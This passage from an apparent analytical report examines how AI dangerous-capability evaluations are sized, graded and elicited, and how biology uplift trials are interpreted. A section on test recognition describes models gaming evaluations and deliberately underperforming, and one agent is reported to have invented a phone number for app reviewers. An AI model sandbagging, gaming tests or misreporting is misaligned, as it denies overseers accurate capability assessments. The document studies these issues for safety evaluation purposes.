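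Suppose 100 tasks consist of 20 groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large as for independent tasks. The 100 tasks therefore give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the undecided band extends 14 points on each side of the tier threshold instead of 8.

Testers with only a few tasks can have the model attempt each one many times, but this removes only part of the error. Suppose, as Miller does for illustration, that a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks. One attempt at each of 100 tasks then gives a standard error of 5 percentage points, while ten attempts at each of ten tasks give 10. Unlimited attempts at the same ten tasks would only reduce it to about 9, because another ten tasks might have been easier or harder.

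Whether that remaining error matters depends on what the tester wants to measure. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The agency analysed results from 22 models and found that some pairs differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. A capability threshold nearly always concerns the wider population, since attackers will not limit themselves to the tester's tasks. The exception is a task so serious that a single success is enough to put the model over the threshold.

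Graders add another source of error when success is a matter of judgement. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied 141 answers from four models on a safety test, with three AI models as judges. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Across the safety test and a separate test of political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. If the same were true of the 100-task test, its undecided band would extend roughly 17 to 27 points on each side.

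Adding tasks does not reduce this error if one judge grades them all. Messing estimated that using three judges and three wordings of the grading prompt would roughly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost. The error is much smaller in cybersecurity tests where a program can check whether an attack worked.

A grader can also be wrong in a consistent direction. If it misses half of all real successes, the upper bound on the true rate after 299 trials with no recorded successes doubles from about 1% to about 2%. A tester who has measured the grader's error rates on answers with known labels can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a corrected AI judge can give a less variable estimate than human graders because it can grade many more answers. The advantage is largest when the true rate is near 50%.

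### Several capabilities, and tests that stop early

A developer usually tests for several dangerous capabilities at once. Suppose it tests for ten, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a model that is exactly at the threshold. If the model is at the threshold for all ten and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities, so each of the ten tests can have at most a 0.5% chance of wrongly clearing the model. Ruling out a 1% success rate then takes 528 straight failures instead of 299. The Simes correction is less strict. It ranks the results and compares them with a graded series of limits.

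A developer needs a correction if it makes a separate claim about each capability and wants all the claims to be right. It doesn't need one if it clears a model only when the model passes all ten tests, because a model that is dangerous in even one respect already has at most a 5% chance of being cleared. But if each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, a model that is safe in all ten respects will pass them all only about 11% of the time.

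Medical schools have a similar problem when students must pass several exams. In *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015) studied 147 students at Heidelberg who had to pass each of three exams. Each exam had a reliability above 0.75, where 1 would mean no measurement error. But the agreement between the overall pass/fail decisions and those from an equivalent set of exams was only 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Only seven students had failed any exam, and when failures are that rare, a few wrong decisions have a large effect on the measure.

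Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also save trials by using a sequential test, in which the tester checks the evidence after every attempt and stops as soon as it is strong enough. They use Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares how well the results so far fit two possible success rates. They found that it gives the same guarantees as a fixed-length test with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

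Suppose the tester considers a 10% success rate dangerous and a 2% rate safe. Each failure multiplies the evidence for the safe rate by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and each success multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. The tester clears the model if the running product reaches 16 and stops without clearing it if the product falls to about 0.21. These limits give about a 5% chance of clearing a dangerous model and a 20% chance of failing to clear a safe one. This sequential test needs 33 attempts to clear a model that never succeeds, whereas a fixed-length test with at least the same power needs 61. If the model succeeds once along the way, the sequential test needs 53. It saves fewer attempts when the model's true rate is between 2% and 10%, because the successes and failures keep offsetting each other.

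Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tools to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too little power to support their reports that a capability was absent. They judged power at the success rates implied by the policy claims that accompanied the evaluations. This is a serious criticism of the claims, but it is not evidence that the models had the capabilities. The criticism also depends on what success rate a critic infers when a threshold doesn't specify one, because a test too small to rule out a 1% rate may be large enough to rule out 10%.

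### How exam boards check a pass mark

To deal with scores near a pass mark, educational testers estimate decision consistency, the share of candidates who would get the same result, pass or fail, if they took an equivalent exam with no memory of the first. For one candidate with a probability q of passing, the chance of getting the same result twice is q² + (1 − q)². *A Practical Comparison of Decision Consistency Estimates* (Wolkowitz and Smith, 2024) cites professional standards that call for an estimate of decision consistency whenever an exam sorts people into categories. Wolkowitz and Smith support a guideline of at least 0.85 for serious decisions, although they accept that some sound exams fall short of it.

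In one worked example, 100 candidates take a ten-question exam with a pass mark of five. The exam's decision consistency is 0.75 by one standard method, so a quarter of the candidates would get a different result if they took it again. Consistency tends to be lowest when many candidates score near the pass mark.

Exam boards usually have to estimate this figure from a single sitting, since people remember the questions. Livingston and Lewis (1993) developed a widely used method for this in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*. A tester can measure consistency more directly in an AI model, because the model can start each attempt with no memory of the last. A developer with enough tasks for two equivalent tests can run both and see whether they put the model in the same tier.

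A developer should be careful about borrowing the 0.85 guideline, because an exam's figure is an average over many candidates, most of whom may be far from the pass mark, while a developer places one model at a time. If a model's true rate is exactly at the mark, it passes about half the time, and its decision consistency is about 0.5 however long the test is. With 100 independent tasks and a mark of 50%, a model has to be about seven points from the mark to reach 0.85. If successive models improve in small steps, some will probably fall closer than that.

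Consistent decisions can also be wrong. Möltner and colleagues distinguish decision consistency from decision accuracy, which is how often the exam passes competent students and fails the others. If a tester leaves out a tool that a model needs, the model may fail every version of the test, which would make the decisions perfectly consistent but inaccurate.

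## The elicitation gap: when the test shows less than the model can do

A tester with a clear threshold and thousands of trials can still put a model in too low a tier, because the model may be able to do more than it did in the test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish only lower bounds on capability, because a model that fails a task might succeed with further training, better tools or a way of using it that the tester did not try.

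One example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in the set (flaws that let an attacker write data outside the memory reserved for it). When a project called Naptime ran the same model with different software around it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

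### What moves a score

A language model only produces text, so it needs agent software to act on a computer. This software passes the model's commands to the machine, returns the results and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still see. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how such software lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and scores depend on how efficiently a model plays compared with people. The benchmark's standard software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters.

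OpenAI changed the software to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. The model then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and generated about a sixth as much text.

More elaborate software does not always raise a model's score. METR (2024), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran several agents on 195 tasks, mostly in programming, computer administration and question answering. Two publicly available agent programs, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's own simple agent running the same model. Small differences in prompts or software can evidently lower a score by accident.

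Giving a model several attempts at each task also raises the score if the tester counts a task as passed when any attempt succeeds. Whether this is appropriate depends on the threat. Someone attacking a computer can often see at once whether an attempt worked, but a novice in a laboratory may not know which of ten suggestions is right. Software can do some of the choosing. One of METR's agents generated eight possible actions at each step and took the one scored highest by a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings.

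Evaluators can leave out even simple techniques. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted omissions that included chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to reason step by step before it answers. Anthropic had noted the omissions in its internal capability report, and it began to track such gaps systematically.

Computing budget matters because a model with more of it can reason for longer or keep working on a task. METR allowed 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task, and its agents' scores had levelled off by that point. On ARC-AGI-3, the effect of extra reasoning depended on the software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by the benchmark's organisers, gives results for a later OpenAI model at six levels of reasoning effort. With the standard software, the model scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With software adapted to OpenAI's models,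 it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level, including the one with no reasoning. A tester who had used only the standard software would have concluded that the score depended heavily on reasoning effort.

Long tasks are expensive to run, so tests that cover many of them tend to keep budgets low. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, put the cost of one Anthropic experiment, in which AI agents wrote a C compiler, at about $20,000. Their own agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000. A person had to step in once, when the agent forgot where some login details were. An automated test without that help might have recorded a failure, even though the agent could do the programming and handle Apple's forms.

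Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, can change a model more than any prompt. In METR's tests, a simple agent using the raw version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, solved about 5% of the tasks. The same kind of agent using OpenAI's June 2023 version solved about 30%. An outside tester may not be able to match what a developer, or a thief with the model's weights, could do. METR had access only to OpenAI's fine-tuning service and thought that full access to the weights might have produced substantially stronger results.

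Refusals also lower a score, because a model may refuse tasks it could do. A model that refuses 40% of tasks and solves half of the others scores 30%. If the refused tasks are no harder than the rest, it would score 50% without refusals. The lower score measures the model with its safeguards working, while the higher one is closer to what an attacker could get by defeating them. OpenAI removes most of this part of the gap by testing versions that almost never refuse.

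### Why more trials do not help

Running more trials reduces sampling error, since lucky and unlucky results tend to cancel out, but it does not reduce the elicitation gap. If the setup lacks a tool or uses a badly written prompt, every trial has the same flaw, and a larger test only gives a more precise estimate of how the model performs with that setup.

Adding more tasks can make a wrong placement more likely. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and a model would solve 60% of tasks with good software but solves only 30% with the tester's. With 20 tasks, the tester would wrongly conclude that the model is below the threshold about 42% of the time. With 100 tasks, this rises to about 99%. With 1,000 tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 27% to 33%, which looks like very strong evidence that the model is below the threshold.

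The tester would usually learn more by using some of those trials to test different setups. But if the tester tries many setups and reports the best score, part of the improvement may be luck. The tester can avoid this by developing the agent on one set of tasks and measuring it on another. METR did this, and left out tasks it had already used to improve its agents.

### How the gap compares with the distance between models

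The same models have taken ARC-AGI-3 with two kinds of software, which allows a clear comparison, although the test does not measure danger. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard software and 100% with the adapted version. The table lists these results with others described above.

| Test | Model | What changed | Before | After | Source |
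|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General agent tasks | GPT-4 | OpenAI's training after the raw model | 5% | 30% | METR |
| General agent tasks | GPT-4 | Better prompts and tools, choice among eight actions | 30% | 38% | METR |
| Buffer overflows | GPT-4 Turbo | New agent software | 5% | 71% | Barnett and Thiergart |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | GPT-5.6 Sol | Software that kept reasoning and summarised old moves | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
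| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | Adapted software | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted software | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Gemini 4 Argon | Adapted software | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |

With the standard software, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. Switching to the adapted software raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 29.7 points, nearly four times that difference. If a tier boundary had been at 80%, GPT-6.2 Astra would have been below it with the standard software and above it with the adapted software. The two models were nearly tied with the adapted software, though this may only mean that the games had become too easy to show a difference between them.

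A large difference between models can exceed the effect of changing the software. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score with the standard software was 7.8%, about 55 percentage points below GPT-6 Astra's. Changing the software didn't raise either model's score by that much.

The gap also differs between models, so a tester cannot correct for it by adding a fixed number of points. Gemini 4 Argon, a Google DeepMind model, was 20.5 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard software but only 2.5 points behind with adapted software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard software, ahead of both. Astra's 100% and Claude's 81.2% come from different setups, so they don't show that Astra is the better player.

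ARC Prize has a good reason to keep its standard software. It told The Decoder that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair (*OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). It now publishes scores both under identical conditions and with a developer's own features, because the two measure different things. A developer deciding on a risk tier mainly needs the second kind of score, since an attacker would use any feature that helped.

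*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) credits METR with showing that, on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation have much larger effects than differences between model versions, citing work from 2024. METR's experiments from March 2024 support a weaker claim. The 26 points gained from OpenAI's training were comparable to the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and METR's own improvements added only 8 more, which was not statistically significant. OpenAI's training could also be counted as a difference between versions rather than as elicitation, because although it drew more out of the same raw model, it also produced the versions that OpenAI released.

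But small losses can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine features of a setup each reduce a model's performance by 5%, only 63% remains. They assume for simplicity that the features act independently, but acknowledge that in practice one can compensate for another. GPT-6 Astra's results are consistent with such compensation, because reasoning effort hardly mattered once the software preserved the model's earlier thinking.

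Training compute is a more natural unit than test points for the distance between tiers. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* uses compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more computing power a developer would need for training to get the same improvement. If new agent software makes a model perform as well as one trained with five times the computing power, the software's gain is five. Anthropic's original buffer allowed for sixfold scaling, so one such improvement would have used up most of it.

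The buffer-overflow result is the only one in the table from a test of a dangerous capability, and it comes from an old model, GPT-4 Turbo. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that newer models may depend less on special software because developers train them to act as agents, although they consider this very uncertain. The ARC-AGI-3 results are a reason to doubt it, because even in 2026, basic decisions about what a model could remember changed the scores of leading models by 25 points or more.

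### Scores that are too high

Tests can also overstate what a model can do. Kapoor and colleagues point out that test questions often leak into training data, word for word or as close paraphrases. A model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. Even without leaks, developers can train on tasks that closely resemble a test, and the improvement may not carry over to messier work outside the test.

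A modest leak of test questions can move a model across a boundary. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a threshold of 50%, and a model's true success rate is exactly 50%. If 20 of the questions have leaked and the model gets all of those right, its expected score rises to 60%. Its chance of scoring the 59 or more needed to rule it in rises from less than 5% to about 63%.

An agent can also find a shortcut, such as satisfying the program that checks its work without doing the task. If it has internet access, it may look up a published solution, which would not help it with a new problem. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reading the record of what the agent did, although the record of a long task can be too large to be sure of catching everything. In their App Store experiment, the record showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which a pass mark alone would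 have hidden.

Success on a test is strong evidence of a capability only if the tester has checked how the model achieved it. A working attack on previously unknown flaws in a real browser is hard to explain without the capability, much harder than a high score on an old set of biology questions.

Leaked questions raise scores and poor elicitation lowers them, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Leaks matter most for question sets, while weak software matters most for agent tasks. Knowing which error is likely helps a tester interpret a score. A low score is stronger evidence of inability when the questions have probably leaked than when they are new, and a high score is stronger evidence of ability when the software is poor than when it is excellent.

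### When a model recognises the test

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations than before. They warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Recognising a test does not by itself lower a model's score, but it lets the model behave differently than it would with ordinary users.

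A model that underperforms only in tests would be especially hard to place in a risk tier, because users could still get the help that testers did not. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in OpenAI's tests without being detected, though it had been instructed to. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists sandbagging among the things Astra's users have to worry about, but this is a commentator's overall judgement, not a measurement from a dangerous capability test.

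Even a moderate chance that a model is deliberately underperforming weakens the evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability. In Kaur's example, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so a failed campaign is nine times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one. If one in five dangerous models would hide its ability, that ratio falls to about 3.2.

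Repeating the campaign would restore little of the lost evidence. A second independent failure would normally raise the ratio from 9 to 81. But if the models that hide an ability do so every time, a second failure raises it only from 3.2 to about 3.9.

Further training may bring out a hidden ability if people can supply examples of the right behaviour, such as finding known software flaws. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this would not work for superhuman abilities or undiscovered kinds of attack, because no examples exist to train on. To rule out such abilities, evaluators need some other reason to believe that the model performed as well as it could.

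### Trying harder, reporting the effort and testing again

For misuse, testers only have to find what an attacker could get a model to do, not everything it could do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, and that testers have some advantages, such as access to versions without safety training and the ability to fine-tune them. Testers lose these advantages if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. They may also draw out more of a model's abilities than amateurs could, but less than a state with large resources and its own specialists.

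A serious effort can therefore support the conclusion that a particular kind of attacker, with a particular kind of access, is unlikely to get more from a model than the testers did, but it cannot establish that the model lacks the ability. This distinction matters most for thresholds about AI systems acting on their own, because such a system might use abilities that no human tester brought out.

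Some evidence suggests that a reasonable elicitation effort reveals much of what a model can do. METR tentatively concluded from its 8-point gain that it is not easy to make a competently fine-tuned model dramatically more capable, although it still expected substantial room for improvement. The ARC-AGI-3 results are weaker evidence against this than they appear, because the standard software lacked a basic feature that the models had in ordinary use. If most large gaps have causes like that, testers can prevent many of them by checking that a model has at least the features its customers get. Gaps that come from techniques nobody has invented yet are much harder to prevent.

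A tester can also check whether the score is still rising as effort increases. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, it could not confidently set an upper bound on their capabilities in the time it had. Small changes to the agent software were still producing substantial gains, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. A score that has stopped rising is more reassuring, but only about the kinds of effort the tester has tried. For example, a bigger budget may not raise the score until someone adds a missing tool.

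Readers can judge a failed test better if the tester publishes what it tried. Zero successes in 20 tasks is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability after weeks of work with fine-tuned models than after an afternoon with a single prompt. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting costs and human interventions, releasing records of what agents did and, where feasible, giving success rates per dollar or over many attempts. In an audit of published evaluations, Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Most of these papers did not test for dangerous capabilities, so the figure may not describe developers' safety reports. Disclosure does not reduce the elicitation gap itself, but it lets other people see what the tester left out and try it.

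METR also suggests adding a safety margin to allow for later improvements by the developer or by outsiders, particularly if someone steals the weights. Its size is hard to choose. A margin of 8 points would have covered METR's own improvements to GPT-4 but not the 66 points that new software added on buffer overflows. Developers can use past gaps to choose a margin, but the next technique could still exceed it.

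Testing a model again after release can catch techniques that appear later. Barnett and Thiergart note that scores on some benchmarks have risen steadily with the same underlying model as people found better ways to use it. Retesting can show that a dangerous capability can no longer be ruled out, but it cannot undo harm already done, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back.

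Frequent retesting also leaves less time for thorough elicitation. Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days late because its teams were still refining their elicitation, and in October 2024 it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The longer interval gives testers more time to find what a model can do, but it can leave a new technique untested for three months longer.

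## Biological weapons: from test scores to real-world help

Better elicitation brings a score closer to what a model can do, but the biological thresholds mostly concern what people could do with the model's help. Nobody can measure that directly, so developers infer it from answers to written questions, from written plans, and from laboratory work on harmless stand-ins.

Good answers lead to a good plan only if people who lack the knowledge think of the right questions and notice when an answer is wrong. A good plan leads to success in the laboratory only if they can also do the work by hand, some of which is hard to learn from text. Success in the laboratory leads to harm only if they can get materials and equipment without attracting attention, and then use what they have made. If any of these conditions isn't met for a particular attacker, high scores at the earlier stages matter little.

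### Question sets that every leading model passes

SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, created the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about problems in virology laboratories, many with images. In the hardest version, a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) note that the answers are not supposed to be findable online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities.

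SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, gives OpenAI's newest model a score of about 61%. The model did equally well on an updated version that is harder to pass by shortcuts. Both scores were about three percentage points higher than those of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It also improved slightly on a test about human pathogens, but did worse on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised biological knowledge. SecureBio found no distinct step change in biological capability.

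A three-point gain is also hard to tell from chance. On 300 independent questions, a score of 61% would have a standard error of about 2.8 points. SecureBio ran the test at least ten times, but repeated runs remove only part of this error.

People disagree about whether this test is saturated. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) called it saturated because even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts. A month later, Ho and Berg described it as the one common public biology test that was not yet saturated. A score of 61% leaves room for improvement, so the test can still rank models. But if the pass mark is the experts' average, the test no longer helps sort leading models into risk tiers, because they all pass.

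SecureBio left refused questions out of its scores, so they measure the model's knowledge rather than the help an ordinary user would get, and the two can differ greatly. On another test, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra without OpenAI's outer filters refused only 2.1% of requests that a well-protected model should turn down. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request.

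### Why a pass settles less than a failure

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI developers and concluded that low scores on question sets are good evidence that a model adds little risk, while high scores are ambiguous. A model that cannot answer questions about laboratory problems is unlikely to be much use to someone who has those problems, but one that answers them correctly may still fail to help, because building a working weapon takes more than correct answers.

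Suppose 95% of dangerous models (those that could substantially help a novice) would pass a question set, and 70% of harmless models would too. A harmless model is then six times as likely to fail as a dangerous one (30% against 5%), so a failure is fairly strong evidence of safety. A dangerous model is only about 1.4 times as likely to pass as a harmless one, so a pass is almost no evidence that the risk is high, although the developer loses its best argument that the risk is low.

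A pass is stronger evidence on some tests than on others. Ho and Berg thought that beating experts on the Virology Capabilities Test lent some credibility to the idea that models could help amateurs, because the questions are hard and cover practical know-how. They were less convinced by a test in which the model must find errors inserted into published laboratory procedures, since an attacker could look up the correct procedure. By their count, in mid-2025 question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

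Tests of similar knowledge can also give conflicting results. Claude Opus 4 beat the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test, but it beat experts on only 17 of 33 biological weapons questions written by staff at the consulting firm Deloitte, short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. The older Sonnet 3.7 had beaten them on 18. Anthropic thought these scores were unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand.

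### Written plans and the placement of Claude Opus 4

A tester has to run a trial with people to find out whether a model's knowledge reaches its users. In 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 participants up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of criteria.

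The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 63%. Anthropic divided each model group's average by the control group's and reported an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Its threat analysis had suggested that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would create significant additional risk.

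At 2.53, Opus 4 was therefore in the acceptable range, below the lower mark of 2.8. Anthropic nevertheless decided that this was too close to the mark to rule out the need for stronger protections, so it released Opus 4 with them as a precaution. It kept Sonnet 4 under the weaker protections.

The numbers support Anthropic's caution. If the control group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's uplift would have been exactly 2.8. Anthropic gave both scores a margin of ±13 points but didn't say what kind of margin it was. If it was the standard deviation among nine people, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If it was already a 95% margin, the interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.4. In both cases, the true uplift could have been well above or below 2.8.

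The trial was better at distinguishing the two models. The 21-point gap between the Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 groups is too large to plausibly be chance on either reading of the margins. This comparison doesn't depend on the control group, whose low and uncertain score makes the ratios so imprecise. But Anthropic tested an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4 than the one it released, which may explain part of the gap.

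Ho and Berg found the upper mark puzzling. Five times the control group's 25% is 125%, and Anthropic had not explained whether a plan could score more than 100%. If it could not, the largest possible uplift in this trial was four times, and no model could have reached the mark. Anthropic's alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would have required a score of 105% if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points.

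Other evidence about Opus 4 was just as mixed. In two long agent tasks on virology, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling the model out, scores above 80% as ruling it in, and scores in between as inconclusive. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other, both with credit for the best of five attempts. Deloitte's experts, who questioned the model over three days, saw substantially increased risk in some parts of the work, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant in the planning trial had also made critical errors.

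A better plan is also only weak evidence of a better chance of success. Anthropic acknowledged that text-based trials leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It was unsure how uplift in an evaluation carried over to the real world and estimated this with a probabilistic model. Ho and Berg complained that outsiders could check little of it, since Anthropic had not published the grading criteria or explained where its marks came from. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards, because the evidence did not rule out the danger.

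### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

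The participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus. The researchers gave them goals but no procedures, and let them try each task as often as they liked. The group with AI could use the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The researchers had registered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome in advance.

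Only four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Even this difference narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session.

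The researchers also pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42. The table compares these results with those of Anthropic's planning trial. The intervals for written plans are calculated assuming that Anthropic's margins are standard deviations and that each group had nine people.

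| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan, Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% | 42% | 1.70 | about 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Written plan, Claude Opus 4 | 25% | 63% | 2.53 | about 1.8 to 3.6 |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 | about 0.97 to 1.60 |
| A typical laboratory task (pooled estimate) | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

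Participants in the laboratory trial could use several companies' models, including Claude Opus 4, which had more than doubled scores for written plans in the other trial. Access to these models produced no clear gain in finished laboratory work. The results don't conflict, because the trials measured different things and the laboratory participants chose freely which models to use. But they do show that a developer makes a large assumption when it treats a good plan as a step towards a weapon.

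### What the null result excludes

The main result excludes more than about a 2.6-fold increase in the completion rate for the core tasks with AI, but it does not exclude a doubling or a halving. The 95% interval for the absolute difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better.

The result contradicts what people expected if the gain is measured in percentage points, but not if it is measured as a ratio. Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of people would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI, a gain of about 22 points. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 points. The trial excludes gains of either size. As ratios, however, the two predictions are 2.1 and 2.25, and both are inside the interval. The tasks were so hard for both groups that even a doubling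 would have added only about seven points.

The low success rates also greatly reduced the trial's statistical power. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a one-sided test would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as each group had.

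Anthropic's lower mark for uplift was 2.8, and the top of the interval is 2.62. A developer that applied the mark to this trial could therefore conclude that the models of mid-2025 fell below it. But the margin is too narrow to rely on, because the interval is based on nine successes.

Counting finished tasks is also a crude way to measure help. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the group with AI had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The group with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Small gains like these could matter to someone with more than eight weeks. They might also multiply across tasks, but this trial doesn't support simply multiplying them. A factor of 1.42 on each of three independent tasks would give a factor of almost 2.9 for completing all three, while the pooled model's estimate for completing all three core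 tasks was only 1.32.

The small effect may partly reflect an elicitation gap on the users' side. About 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image to a model, although all had received four hours of training in using such models. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The models also often made mistakes in the task that required specific genetic sequences, and a novice is unlikely to spot such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

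The result was also out of date by the time it appeared. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the last session. Participants had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks of the trial, and to Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. By publication, Anthropic had also released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The trial only narrowly excluded a large effect for the models it tested, so it cannot rule one out for the next generation.

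Developers cannot easily fit such trials into their release schedules. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Hong and colleagues' laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks. Ho and Berg suggested running laboratory trials at regular intervals, such as every six months, instead of for every model. Developers would then have to judge newer models by how much their scores on cheaper tests had changed since the last trial.

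### From the laboratory to harm

Even a large effect in the laboratory would not show how much harm a model could cause. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. The researchers warn against concluding that their participants could have set up a working laboratory or carried out a whole project alone.

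Sceptics consider these missing parts the main obstacle, because a well-equipped virology laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg reply that quite a lot of people already have access to one. The trial therefore probably makes success look too easy for a student working at home, but it may make success look too hard for a laboratory employee with years to spare and a strong motive.

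Developers have mostly stopped trying to determine whether their models cross the risk threshold for known weapons. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology, and Anthropic treats its strongest models as having crossed its lower threshold. Neither the planning trial nor the laboratory trial showed that a model had crossed the threshold. The developers chose these ratings mainly because they lost the evidence that once supported a low-risk rating, rather than because they had proof of danger.

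### The higher boundary

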